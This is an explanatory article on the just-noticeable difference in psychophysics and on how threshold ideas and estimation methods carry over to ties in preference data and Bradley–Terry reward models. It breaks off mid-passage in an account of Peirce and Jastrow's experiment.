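# The just-noticeable difference and its use in modelling indifference in preference data

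## What a just-noticeable difference is, and what preference data are

A person who holds a 100 g weight in one hand and a 101 g weight in the other will usually find it hard to say which is heavier. The same person may find it just as hard to choose between two chatbot answers about boiling an egg that give the same instructions in different words. For the weights, psychologists can measure how large the difference must be for the person to notice it. This *just-noticeable difference* (JND) is the change in a stimulus that a person detects at a chosen rate, often 75% correct when the person must pick one of two options. Guessing gives 50%, so 75% is halfway between guessing and always being correct. If this person's JND at 100 g is 2 g by that standard, they will correctly pick the 101 g weight less than 75% of the time.

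A difference smaller than the JND still affects a person's answers. If errors follow a bell curve, someone who judges a 2 g difference correctly 75% of the time will judge a 1 g difference correctly about 63% of the time, even if the two weights feel the same. Psychologists call the curve of accuracy against the size of the difference, from guessing up to certainty, the *psychometric function*. The JND is one point on that curve, chosen by convention.

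Economists, psychologists and AI researchers have applied the idea to preferences. In their view, a person who calls two options equal may value one more than the other, by an amount too small to notice. This matters in AI because developers train chatbots on large collections of human judgments about which of two answers is better, and some of the annotators who make these judgments report that neither is.

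### Weber's law

The JND goes back to Ernst Heinrich Weber, a physiologist in Leipzig, who in the 1830s had people compare pairs of weights and pairs of lines. He found that what counts is the ratio between the two stimuli. For weights, the increase that people just notice is about one fortieth: they can tell 41 g from 40 g, but at 80 g they need 82 g. In modern notation,

ΔI = kI

where I is the intensity of the stimulus, ΔI is the JND in the same physical units, and k is a constant, the *Weber fraction*. Weber published the finding in a Latin monograph on touch in 1834 and returned to it in a German handbook article in 1846. The monograph already dealt with fractions for heaviness, line length and pitch, as Murray and Link note. Weber wrote no formula. His former student Gustav Fechner supplied the mathematics and the name "Weber's law".

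The law is an approximation. In a 2021 review of the evidence, *The Weber–Fechner Law*, the psychologist Daniel Algom noted that k often varies, particularly for faint stimuli. For sound intensity, ΔI = kI^g fits better, with g at about 0.8 to 0.9. If g is 0.85, a tenfold increase in intensity raises the JND only about sevenfold, so people can tell loud sounds apart better than the law predicts.

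Algom also points out that the formula leaves out how large a difference feels. I and ΔI are both physical quantities, and the person reports only that two stimuli differ. Someone may need a 2 g change to notice a difference at 100 g and a 4 g change at 200 g, but we cannot infer from Weber's law whether the two changes feel equally large.

### Fechner's scale of sensation

Fechner wanted to measure the feeling as well. He coined the word *psychophysics*, for the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, in *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860), which many consider the start of scientific psychology. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) stress in *The Fechnerian Idea* that thresholds interested him only as data for a mathematical theory of how different two stimuli seem.

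Grams measure weight, but felt heaviness comes with no unit. In the textbook account of Fechner's theory, the JND supplies one. Suppose that the Weber fraction for weights is 2%. Starting from 100 g, the next weight that a person just notices as heavier is 102 g, then 104.04 g, then 106.12 g. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.02, so the number of steps n from 100 g to 200 g solves 1.02ⁿ = 2:

n = ln 2 / ln 1.02 = 0.6931 / 0.0198 ≈ 35

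The first of these steps adds 2 g and the last adds nearly 4 g. Going from 200 g to 400 g takes another 35 steps, although it adds twice as many grams. The number of steps depends on the fraction. With Weber's fraction of one fortieth it is 28, and an experimenter who requires a higher rate of detection will find a larger fraction and fewer steps. For any constant fraction, doubling a weight takes the same number of steps from any starting weight.

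A count of steps is not yet an amount of feeling. The textbook account gets from one to the other by assuming that every JND feels equally large, an assumption that psychologists call Fechner's postulate. Write c for the felt size of one step and I₀ for the faintest stimulus that the person can detect at all. For small k, the strength of the sensation, ψ, is then

ψ = (c/k) ln(I/I₀)

This is Fechner's law. Multiplying the stimulus by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the sensation, so on this scale 200 g is as far above 100 g as 400 g is above 200 g.

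### Stevens's objection

A century later the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens rejected the scale. Detecting a difference is one thing, he held, and the size of a sensation is another. He therefore asked people for the size directly, having them assign numbers to how loud, bright or heavy a stimulus seemed. Stevens (1958), in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, summed up the result as a rule that equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation ratios, where Fechner had equal sensation differences. The corresponding formula is a power law,

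ψ = MIᵇ

with M a constant that depends on the units and b an exponent that varies with the sense. Experiments in Stevens's tradition put b at about 1.45 for lifted weights and about 0.33 for the brightness of a patch of light in the dark. Doubling a weight would thus make it feel about 2.7 times as heavy, while doubling the light would make it look only about a quarter brighter.

Weber's law is compatible with this. Algom retraces a derivation by the Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman, who got a power law by keeping Weber's law and replacing Fechner's postulate with the assumption that each just-noticeable step adds a constant *fraction* to the sensation. With k at 2% and b at 1.45, each step in the weights example above adds about 2.9% to the felt heaviness, so the thirty-fifth step feels about 2.7 times as large as the first. Fechner and Stevens could agree on every threshold and on the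 count of 35 but disagree about how much each step adds to the sensation.

Stevens also criticised the common practice of measuring the distance between two stimuli by how often people confuse them. He allowed that this might work for some kinds of stimuli but thought it was often wrong for those that vary in intensity. *On the psychophysical law* (Stevens, 1957) separates continua that concern "how much", such as loudness, from continua that concern "what kind and where", such as position. The quality of a chatbot's answer does not obviously belong to either group.

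Stevens's own method also has a gap. The numbers that people call out follow a power law, but Stevens assumed that those numbers were proportional to the sensations, and Algom finds that he never justified this assumption. To call a weight "a 27", a person needs a private rule for turning feelings into numerals, which nobody can check, whereas saying which of two weights is heavier is about the simplest response a person can give. The dispute therefore rests on a choice of assumption that threshold measurements cannot settle. Fechner's followers assume that equally noticeable differences in sensation are equal in size, while Stevens assumed that the reported numbers measure the size of the sensations.

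### The defence of Fechner's derivation

Critics also attacked Fechner's mathematics. In 1886 the physicist Adolf Elsas found that putting a single just-noticeable step back into Fechner's law gives a felt size of (c/k) ln(1 + k), when it was supposed to be c. The two differ by 1% when k is 2%, and by more than 12% when k is 30%. Fechner replied the following year that k has to be small. Algom reports that in 1958 Duncan Luce and Ward Edwards showed a more general problem: Fechner's way of passing from small steps to a smooth curve yields equal steps under Weber's law and a few related rules, but fails for other rules linking the JND to intensity.

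Dzhafarov and Colonius answer that the critics had the wrong derivation in view. They find two derivations in the *Elemente*, and neither makes any use of JNDs. Both start from the premise that how different two stimuli seem depends only on the ratio between them. Fechner called this premise "Weber's law" too, which caused much of the later confusion. He also took differences to add up: the felt difference from 100 g to 400 g equals the difference from 100 g to 200 g plus the difference from 200 g to 400 g. Writing F for the unknown function that turns a ratio into a felt difference, the two premises together require

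F(2) + F(2) = F(4)

and likewise for every other pair of ratios. The only well-behaved functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Fechner's law follows without any mention of thresholds. If Weber's law about JNDs happens to hold as well, then neighbouring stimuli one JND apart always stand in the same ratio, and so they always feel equally different. The equality of the steps, which Stevens and others took for Fechner's starting point, becomes a consequence.

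This clears Fechner of faulty reasoning, but it does less to show that his scale is right, because the ratio premise is itself a claim about how things feel, and somebody who accepts Stevens's power law will deny it. Dzhafarov and Colonius themselves ask why felt difference should depend on the ratio and not on, say, the difference between square roots. They see the lasting part of Fechner's work as a more general procedure for defining the distance between two stimuli. At each point on the stimulus range, the experimenter measures how quickly the probability of answering "greater" rises as the comparison stimulus moves away. The distance is the sum of these local sensitivities between one stimulus and the other. The procedure needs only people's choices and a decision to let discriminability stand for distance, and it does not require a logarithm or a constant Weber fraction.

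### From weights to values

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli applied such a scale to what people want in 1738, more than a century before the *Elemente*. He assumed that the value of a small gain in money is inversely proportional to the wealth its owner already has, and from this he derived a logarithmic scale for the value of wealth. On that scale, gaining 100 ducats means as much to someone who has 1,000 as gaining 1,000 ducats means to someone who has 10,000. Bernoulli could still measure the stimulus by counting ducats, but handwriting, opinions and written answers have no comparable quantity to count.

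Louis Thurstone, a psychologist in Chicago, found a way to do without the physical measurement. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began from the observation that there is a JND only because people are inconsistent: the same person, comparing the same pair twice, may answer differently. He explained this by supposing that an item makes a slightly different impression each time, scattered around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. The more often people choose one item over another, the further apart the typical values must lie. His *law of comparative judgment* is

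S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the typical values of the two items, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how widely impressions of each item scatter, and r is the correlation between the two scatters. The term x₁₂ is the observed share of choices for item 1, converted into standard deviations of a bell curve. If impressions of all items scatter equally and independently, and we use that scatter as the unit, the right-hand side becomes 1.41 times x₁₂. A 75% share then means the two items are 0.95 units apart.

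The formula does not use the weights in grams, so it applies to anything that people can rank in pairs. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone asked 266 students to compare the seriousness of 19 offences, two at a time. Forgery was judged worse than bootlegging by 75.4% of them, which puts the two offences roughly one JND apart by the 75% convention. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he replaced the question "Which of these cylinders is the heavier?" with one about which nationalities 239 students would rather associate with. The fitted scale reproduced the observed shares to within three percentage points on average. When he gave the students some of the same pairs twice, the observed shares changed by two points. In both studies, Thurstone told the students to mark an answer for every pair and to guess where they could not decide. This is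 a *forced choice*, and the resulting data do not show who felt unable to tell.

Two difficulties remain despite the good fit. First, each student judged each pair of offences only once, so a share of 75% may mean that every student could just barely see a difference, or that three quarters of them saw an obvious one and the rest saw the reverse. Thurstone called the step from one person's repeated judgments to a group's single judgments a weak point in his argument. Second, equal rates of noticing imply equal differences only when the items are equally ambiguous. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, imagined three handwriting specimens, each 1.5 times as ambiguous as the one before. People might prefer the second to the first, and the third to the second, in 71% of comparisons each, although the gap in quality between the second and third is 1.5 times the gap between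 the first and second.

### Preference data and reward models

Developers of AI systems collect judgments in much the same form. An *annotator*, who may be a person or another AI model, sees a request and two outputs, such as the two answers about the egg, and records which output is better. Each record holds the request, the outputs and the verdict, and researchers call a collection of these records *preference data*. In some collections annotators must pick one output, while in others they can also record a *tie*, meaning that neither output is better.

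Annotators cannot judge every output that a system might produce, so developers often train a *reward model* on the records. A reward model is usually a language model that developers have adapted to return a single number, a score, for any output. To connect scores with verdicts they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the *reward gap* is Δ = r_A − r_B, and the *Bradley–Terry model* gives the probability that an annotator prefers A as

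P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Suppose one egg answer scores 1.5 and the other 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer. If the scores were equal, each answer would have a 50% chance of being preferred. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged. The formula closely resembles Thurstone's simplest case, but uses a logistic curve instead of the bell curve. It turns choice frequencies into distances in the same way.

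Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the annotators' verdicts as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each verdict is the negative logarithm of its probability. When the gap between two scores is 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a verdict in favour of the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 for a verdict against it, so repeated verdicts against it bring the scores closer together. To train the chatbot, developers have it produce answers, score them with the reward model, and use a learning algorithm to make high-scoring answers more likely. A small error in the gap between two kinds of answer can therefore become a consistent tendency in the finished chatbot.

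Applied to preference data, the 75% convention corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. The correspondence is loose because "75% correct" has no exact counterpart here. With weights, an experimenter can use a balance to check which is heavier and mark each answer right or wrong. With the egg answers, we can measure only how often annotators agree with one another or with themselves. Thurstone noted the same difference in his study of offences. A psychophysicist knows the stimuli and measures how finely people discriminate between them, while someone building a scale of values has to infer both the values and the fineness of discrimination from the same judgments.

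The Bradley–Terry model also has no threshold below which a difference stops affecting choice. A gap of 0.1 gives a 52.5% chance of preferring the better answer, and a gap of 0.01 gives 50.25%. The model assigns no probability to a tie, yet annotators do decline to choose when the form allows it. One possible explanation extends Weber's finding from weights to answers, so that the two outputs differ in value by less than the annotator can notice. An annotator might also value the two answers exactly equally, or clearly see that each is better in a different respect and refuse to rank them. All three cases produce the same record, which raises the question of whether a report of "no preference" is good evidence of a difference below a threshold.

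## How a threshold is estimated

To explain a tie as a difference below a threshold, a researcher needs a way to estimate the threshold. Psychologists have had methods for doing this with weights, sounds and lights since Fechner's day. Suppose a person compares a standard weight of 100 g with a slightly heavier one. In the long run, they pick the heavier weight 57% of the time when the difference is 1 g, 63% at 2 g, 75% at 4 g and 90% at 8 g. By the 75% convention, their JND is 4 g, double the 2 g in the earlier weights example. The experimenter doesn't know these percentages at the start and has to estimate them from the person's answers.

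### Limits and adjustment

In the *method of limits*, the experimenter keeps the standard weight at 100 g and changes the comparison weight in fixed steps. A series might start at 90 g and rise in 2 g steps. After each lift, the person says whether the comparison is lighter or heavier than the standard, and the series stops when the answer changes. Ehrenstein and Ehrenstein, in *Psychophysical Methods*, take the difference between the two weights on that last trial as the estimate, so if the person first says "heavier" at 104 g, the estimate is 4 g. The experimenter then runs a falling series from a clearly heavier weight, alternates rising and falling series several times, and averages the results.

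The method is prone to two opposite errors, which Tan and Pizlo (2005), in *Classical Psychophysical Methods*, call habituation and expectation. In habituation, a person who has said "lighter" six times in a row may go on saying it after the weights have begun to feel equal. In expectation, a person who knows that a change is due may report it early. Ehrenstein and Ehrenstein give a worked example for the faintest visible light in which responses change at 4.8 units on average in the upward series and 3.2 in the downward series, as habituation would produce. Averaging the two gives 4.0, but this removes the error only if it is equally large in both directions. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, adds that the result can depend on the starting level and step size, and that most trials are too far from the threshold to provide much information about it.

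In the *method of adjustment*, the person controls the stimulus. They might turn a knob to change a sound, or pour sand into a cup until it feels just heavier than the standard. The experimenter records the final setting. Alternatively, the person repeatedly tries to make the cup feel as heavy as the standard, and the experimenter uses the scatter of the settings to measure sensitivity. The method is quick, but the person knows which way the stimulus is changing and decides when to stop. Imprecise hand movements also add to the scatter.

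A person asked to find a "just noticeable" difference must decide what counts as noticeable. In *The Psychophysics of Movement*, a summary of their 1892 monograph on more than 20,000 judgments, Cattell and Fullerton objected that a difference chosen this way is "without objective criterion". In one of their experiments, an observer moved an arm 500 mm and then tried to move it just noticeably further. The average overshoot was 39 mm, but the averages for groups of 100 attempts ranged from 21.5 mm to 60.1 mm. The observer's precision was nearly the same in the groups with the lowest and highest averages, where the movements scattered by 8.9 mm and 9.8 mm respectively. When the same observer had to judge which of two movements was longer, they could tell a difference of only 11 mm 75% of the time.

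Cattell and Fullerton also found that the people who thought they could perceive the smallest differences were often the worst at it. Cattell later pointed out in *The time of perception as a measure of differences in intensity* that the instruction given to observers is ambiguous. Some observers look for a difference they will seldom get wrong, in which case the experimenter would do better to count the errors. Others try to make one difference feel as noticeable as another, which means judging the size of sensations, the task on which Fechner and Stevens disagreed.

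### Constant stimuli and the psychometric function

In the *method of constant stimuli*, the experimenter chooses a set of comparison weights in advance, usually five to nine, and presents them in random order, each at least 20 times. Because the person cannot predict the next weight, habituation and expectation affect the answers less. The experimenter records the percentage of correct answers for each weight. If the person judges each of the four differences 100 times, the experimenter might count 57, 63, 75 and 90 correct answers.

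The next step is to draw a smooth curve through these points. This is the psychometric function, a term that the psychologist F. M. Urban coined in 1908 by analogy with the curve that relates the probability of dying to age, as García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2019), in *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions*, recount. Write d for the weight of the second object minus the weight of the first. One common version of the curve is

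P("second is heavier") = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + e^(−(d − b)/s))

The three parameters describe different things about the person:

- The scale s sets the slope. A small s means a steep curve and a person who discriminates finely. For our person s is 3.64 g, which reproduces all four percentages when b and λ are zero. Near d = 0 each extra gram then adds about 7 percentage points.
- The bias b is the difference at which the two weights feel equal. Nearly all of Cattell and Fullerton's observers felt the second weight as relatively heavier, and the resulting constant error ranged from 0.5 g to 6.8 g.
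- The lapse rate λ is the share of wrong answers that remains however large the difference, because the person blinked, or pressed the wrong button.

Lapses are rare, but even one can badly distort the fitted curve. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, describe an observer who completes six blocks of 50 trials and lapses once, on the last trial, where the stimulus is far above threshold. If the experimenter assumes that lapses never happen, that one answer cuts the fitted slope from 1.05 to 0.56. The curve flattens because a steeper one would predict near-perfect performance at that stimulus level, giving the error a probability close to zero. Letting the lapse rate λ take any value up to 0.06 restores the slope to 1.06.

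With the curve in hand, the experimenter reads off the difference that corresponds to the chosen percentage. Ignoring bias and lapses, the difference needed for a proportion p of correct answers is

d = s × ln(p / (1 − p))

At 75% correct, the odds are 3 to 1 and the threshold is 3.64 × ln 3 = 4.0 g. At two-thirds correct, the odds are 2 to 1 and the threshold is 3.64 × ln 2 = 2.5 g. Both values come from the same person, weights and answers, and neither is more correct than the other, so a JND in grams means little unless the percentage is reported with it. *The History of Dipper Functions* (Solomon, 2009) reports JNDs at 82% correct, a criterion that would give a threshold of 5.5 g here.

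A precise estimate requires many trials. Cattell and Fullerton thought that at least 100 were necessary, and more with an unpractised observer. With weights of about 100 g, their nine observers needed a difference of between 5 g and 8.2 g to be right three times out of four. For the person in our example, even 400 trials would leave a standard error of about half a gram on the 4 g threshold, if the curve has the right shape. Levitt adds that pooling all the trials hides any drift in the person's sensitivity during the session.

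### Forced choice

Even when the order is random, people differ in how willing they are to report a difference. Suppose two people have exactly the same impressions, scattered around the true difference as needed to produce the percentages above. One says "different" whenever the felt difference exceeds 4 g in either direction, while the other waits until it exceeds 8 g. Given two weights 4 g apart, the first says "different" on 60% of trials and the second on 29%. An experimenter who took these answers as a measure of sensitivity would wrongly conclude that the first person is much more sensitive.

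If the experimenter instead asks which weight is heavier and requires an answer, both people are right 75% of the time. This method is called *two-alternative forced choice*. Neither person can apply their own standard for what counts as different, because "different" is not one of the possible answers. They pick whichever weight feels heavier, even if only slightly. Signal detection theory formalizes this separation between sensitivity and willingness to report a difference.

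Experimenters who keep the yes-or-no question can separately estimate a person's willingness to say yes. Tan and Pizlo suggest including "catch trials" with a true intensity of zero, since a person who reports something on these trials has a lax standard. A third approach lets people say that they are undecided. Urban's observers could call the weights equal, and Fechner, according to García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, counted each undecided answer as half right and half wrong. Cattell and Fullerton advised against accepting "doubtful" as an answer and preferred to force a choice and record the person's confidence in it.

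Forced choice leaves one kind of bias in place, a preference for the first or the second position. If our person feels the second weight as 2 g heavier than it is, they will be right 84% of the time when the second weight is 4 g heavier, but only 63% of the time when the first is 4 g heavier. Experimenters therefore present both orders equally often. The average is then 74%, only slightly below the unbiased figure.

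When the same people do the same task under different methods, the fitted curves regularly differ by more than the usual theory allows. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana explain this by dividing each answer into three stages: the person senses something, decides what it amounts to, and selects a response. They argue that some answer formats make it impossible to separate these stages.

### Staircases

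The method of constant stimuli spends many trials on differences that are far too easy or hard. An *adaptive* procedure uses the answers so far to choose the next difference. The simplest is the staircase, which makes the task harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. It settles where correct and wrong answers are equally likely. In a forced choice, that would be at a difference of zero, where the person is guessing.

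Levitt's remedy was to change the rule for moving. In a *two-down, one-up* staircase the experimenter reduces the difference only after two correct answers in a row and increases it after any wrong answer. Let p be the probability of a correct answer at the current difference. The chance of two correct answers in a row is p², and every other outcome leads to an increase, so its chance is 1 − p². The staircase stops drifting when these are equal:

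p² = 0.5, so p = √0.5 ≈ 0.707

For our person, the chance of two correct answers in a row, p², is 0.56 at 4 g, so the difference tends to shrink. At 2 g it is 0.40, so the difference tends to grow. The trials therefore gather around 3.2 g, where p² = 0.5 and the person is right 70.7% of the time. If the rule instead requires three correct answers in a row, the trials gather where p³ = 0.5, which means p is 79.4% and the difference is 4.9 g. The experimenter continues until the staircase has reversed direction at least six or eight times, then averages the turning points.

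The only essential assumption of the staircase procedure is that larger differences are easier to judge, but its efficiency depends on the step size. Levitt estimates that a first step twice the ideal size reduces efficiency by a quarter, while a first step half the ideal size removes nearly all of it. Participants may also work out the rule and anticipate the next stimulus. To prevent this, experimenters run two staircases at once and switch between them at random.

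Unequal steps let the experimenter choose almost any target. If p is the probability of a downward step, the staircase balances when p times the size of the downward step equals (1 − p) times the size of the upward step, because the average move is then zero. To target 75%, the upward step must be three times the downward one. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) describes such a staircase for measuring how well people notice differences in acceleration.

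A staircase gives little information about the shape of the psychometric function. Solomon recommends collecting complete functions where possible, and regrets that a staircase in one of his experiments, on the tilt of textures, left too little data to compare the shape with a bell curve.

### Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods use all of a person's answers, together with what the experimenter knew beforehand, whereas a staircase uses only the last few answers. The best known is QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983. *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method* (King-Smith et al., 1994) describes how it works. The experimenter begins with a probability for every possible threshold. After each answer, a computer multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with that threshold would have given that answer. The next stimulus is set at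 the threshold that now seems most likely.

Three candidate thresholds are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the experimenter thinks a 75% threshold of 4 g is twice as likely as either 2 g or 8 g, and first presents a 4 g difference. At that difference, a person with a 2 g threshold would be right 90% of the time, one with a 4 g threshold 75%, and one with an 8 g threshold 63%. Multiplying each threshold's initial probability by the chance that a person with that threshold would give the observed answer, then rescaling so the results sum to 1, gives the following probabilities.

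| Possible threshold | Before the trial | After a correct answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 g | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| 4 g | 50% | 49% | 52% |
| 8 g | 25% | 21% | 38% |

A wrong answer moves the probabilities further than a correct one, because a correct answer is often a lucky guess. With so few candidates, the most likely threshold stays at 4 g either way, and QUEST would present 4 g again. King-Smith and colleagues found in simulations that the average of the distribution is a better place for the next trial than its peak. In this example, the average would be 5.3 g after a wrong answer and 4.2 g after a correct one. They also fitted the starting distribution to 18,944 thresholds from their own laboratory instead of guessing it.

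In the forced-choice version of QUEST that King-Smith and colleagues examined, the "threshold" is the stimulus that people get right 89.7% of the time. For the person in our example, that would be 7.9 g, about twice their 75% threshold. QUEST assumes that everyone's curve has the same shape, that the threshold stays constant during the session, and that one answer does not influence the next.

Later methods estimate the slope as well as the threshold. The Psi method, from 1999, selects the stimulus whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about both. Psi-marginal, from 2013, lets the experimenter concentrate on the parameters of interest and treat others, such as the lapse rate, as nuisance parameters. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, tested these methods on simulated participants with 60 to 120 trials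 each. At 120 trials, psi-marginal was 3.6 times as precise as constant stimuli. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged constant stimuli because the researchers fixed the lapse rate during fitting, although it varied between simulated participants. They acknowledge that this added to the bias of constant stimuli.

In some tasks, performance improves with the stimulus up to a point and then falls, as when the images in the two eyes become too different to merge into a sense of depth. In the same simulations, every method had a typical error above 4,000% on such tasks if it assumed steady improvement. Allowing for the fall removed most of this error, but the method of constant stimuli then assigned a measurable threshold to more than half of the participants who were answering at random. Psi-marginal did so for about 4% of them at 60 trials and almost none at 120.

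Despite the rankings, many laboratories still use staircases or constant stimuli, according to Chopin and colleagues, and others combine methods. In *Multisensory Integration and Sensory Substitution Across Vision, Audition, and Haptics* (2025), researchers enlarged a change in a sight, sound or touch until participants said they were sure they had perceived it. They then required participants to name the direction of the change, and raised the level if fewer than 80% of the answers were right. After that, they ran QUEST with this estimate as its starting point. The procedure uses the self-chosen threshold that Cattell and Fullerton distrusted, but only as a first estimate, which the direction test checks objectively.

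More recent methods use neural networks that learn from simulated experiments how to choose trials. *ALINE* (2025) reports threshold and slope estimates with accuracy comparable to those from psi-marginal and QUEST+, an extension of QUEST. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) presents a successor system and also compares it with psi-marginal, among other baselines.

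### From grams to reward gaps

With no bias and no lapses, the curve for the weights is the Bradley–Terry model, except that it divides the difference in grams by s, whereas Bradley–Terry uses the reward gap Δ without scaling. The 75% threshold, which is s × ln 3 grams for the weights, is therefore a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.10.

Chess rankings and some chatbot rankings express the same kind of gap in Elo points. A competitor rated D points higher than another wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a 75% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. Each of the conventions above has a counterpart in preference data.

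| Share correct, or share preferring the better option | Where the convention comes from | Weights example | Reward gap | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | Odds of 2 to 1 | 2.5 g | 0.69 | 120 |
| 70.7% | Two-down, one-up staircase | 3.2 g | 0.88 | 153 |
| 75% | Halfway from guessing to certainty | 4.0 g | 1.10 | 191 |
| 79.4% | Three-down, one-up staircase | 4.9 g | 1.35 | 234 |
| 82% | Solomon | 5.5 g | 1.52 | 263 |
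| 89.7% | QUEST with forced choice | 7.9 g | 2.16 | 376 |

Dividing any entry in the grams column by 3.64 gives the reward gap beside it. The 3.64 came from an experiment, but the reward gaps, including the threshold of 1.10, follow from algebra and required no judgments from annotators.

The reason is that the two scales use different units. Cattell (1893), in *On Errors of Observation*, equated what these methods measure with the physicist's error of observation, the scatter of repeated readings. With weights, the experimenter expresses a person's scatter in grams. Someone twice as sensitive would have an s of 1.82 g and a threshold of 2 g, but the two weights would still be 4 g apart. The Bradley–Terry scale uses the scatter itself as its unit. If 75% of one group's judgments favour the better egg answer and 90% of a more careful group's do, the gap between the two answers is 1.10 for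 the first group and 2.20 for the second. The threshold is 1.10 for both groups because it is a fixed multiple of the scatter.

A fitted scale can still be tested against data. If annotators prefer answer A to B in 75% of comparisons, and B to C in 75%, each gap is 1.10, so A and C are 2.20 apart and the model predicts that annotators will prefer A to C in 90% of comparisons. Which pairs of answers lie within 1.10 of each other also depends on the data. But the number 1.10 is not evidence that people stop noticing differences at that point.

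Lapses distort this scale as well. If annotators give the wrong answer 5% of the time even when the better output is obvious, a pair on which attentive annotators would agree 99% of the time shows only 94% agreement, and its fitted gap is 2.8 instead of the true 4.6. For a pair with 75% agreement among attentive annotators, the gap falls only from 1.10 to 0.97. Lapses therefore shrink large gaps more than small ones, and the basic Bradley–Terry model has no lapse rate to correct for this.

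### What a threshold for quality lacks

To measure a threshold whose value isn't determined in advance, an experimenter needs a scale for the difference between stimuli, such as grams for weights. Ehrenstein and Ehrenstein describe the physical stimulus as the "reference system" of psychophysics, and written answers have none. An experimenter therefore can't use a staircase procedure to compare two egg recipes, because there is no unit for setting how much better one is than the other, or for halving the step after an annotator answers correctly.

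Researchers could build a substitute by planting one, two or four factual errors in an otherwise identical answer. Every trial would then have a correct response, which would give a proper threshold, but only for noticing errors. Tone, clarity and completeness would each need a separate axis, and they may not trade off at a fixed rate. Along some axes, quality would also rise and then fall. A longer answer, for example, may be better up to a point and then worse. In that situation, the threshold methods that Chopin and colleagues tested were wrong by thousands of per cent.

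Preference data also lacks repeated trials. Comparing two weights takes a few seconds, and people remember little from one trial that would help with the next. If comparing two chatbot answers takes two minutes, the 400 trials that located the 4 g threshold to within half a gram would take more than 13 hours. The annotator would also recognise the egg recipes by the second reading and could repeat the earlier judgment, so later trials would add almost no information. People who collect preference data therefore tend to take one judgment from each of several people, or only one judgment in total. A single judgment is compatible with almost any gap between the answers, and pooling judgments across people brings back Thurstone's problem of telling uncertainty from disagreement.

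## Whether any difference is too small to tell

The 75% convention marks a point on a curve but does not establish whether the curve ever goes flat. Someone with a JND of 4 g might still do slightly better than guessing when two weights differ by 0.1 g. Or there might be a true cut-off, say 2 g, below which they can only guess. If such a cut-off existed for chatbot answers, a tie could mean that the difference lies below it, and forcing the annotator to choose would add no information.

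The two views predict different results in a forced choice. With a cut-off at 2 g, the person is right 50% of the time at any smaller difference. If judgment is noisy but continuous, the person in the earlier example is right 57% of the time at 1 g, 53% at half a gram and 50.7% at a tenth of a gram. Their advantage over guessing shrinks with the difference and disappears only when the weights are equal.

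### Peirce and Jastrow's experiment

Charles Sanders Peirce, a lecturer in logic at Johns Hopkins University, and his doctoral student Joseph Jastrow began testing these predictions in December 1883. In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), they first argued that the idea of a cut-off was odd in itself. Psychologists agreed that sensation grows continuously with the stimulus, so any cut-off had to arise when people compare two sensations. But errors of comparison seemed to come from many small disturbances between the skin and the brain. Such errors follow a bell curve, which implies that there is no cut-off. Over enough trials, people should judge the stronger stimulus to be stronger more often than not, however small the difference.

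For the experiment, they adapted a post-office scale so that its beam pressed against the subject's fingertip. A kilogram in the pan pressed on the finger with a quarter of its weight. The operator then added or removed a small extra weight, usually 15, 30 or 60 g. This weight sat in a little cork-bottomed pan that hung from a rubber thread and landed on flannel, which prevented noise and jolts. A rubber cap kept the subject from feeling cold metal, and a screen hid the operator's movements.

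In each trial the pressure either rose and then fell or fell and then rose, and the subject had to say which. The operator took the order from the colour of the next card in a shuffled pack of 25, so the subject could not guess it by anticipating the operator's choices. The two men took turns as subject, and each completed 150 trials in a two-hour sitting. Cristalli and Jackson (2023), in *From Postal Scale to Psychological Apparatus*, call this the first experiment to use both blinding and randomization thoroughly.

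The subject also rated his confidence in every answer from 0 to 3. A 3 meant confidence as strong as one could have about such sensations, a 2 meant a little confidence, and a 1 meant a distinct leaning toward one answer. A 0 meant no preference for either answer, "so that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all", but he had to answer anyway. The table shows how many answers were wrong at each level.

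| Confidence | Peirce, 15–60 g | Jastrow, 15–60 g | Jastrow, 5–20 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 of 706 (38%) | 340 of 1,123 (30%) | 522 of 1,560 (33%) |
| 1 | 51 of 282 (18%) | 97 of 594 (16%) | 16 of 115 (14%) |
| 2 | 10 of 102 (10%) | 12 of 196 (6%) | no trials |
| 3 | 1 of 35 (3%) | 2 of 62 (3%) | no trials |

Peirce made 270 errors in his 706 zero-confidence trials, whereas guessing would have produced about 353. The chance of making 270 or fewer by guessing is less than one in a billion, and Jastrow's results are even further from what guessing would produce. Both men were therefore responding to differences they did not think they felt.

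Confidence also rose with accuracy in a regular way. If p is the probability of being right and c is a constant for each person, the average confidence mark m roughly followed

m = c log(p / (1 − p))

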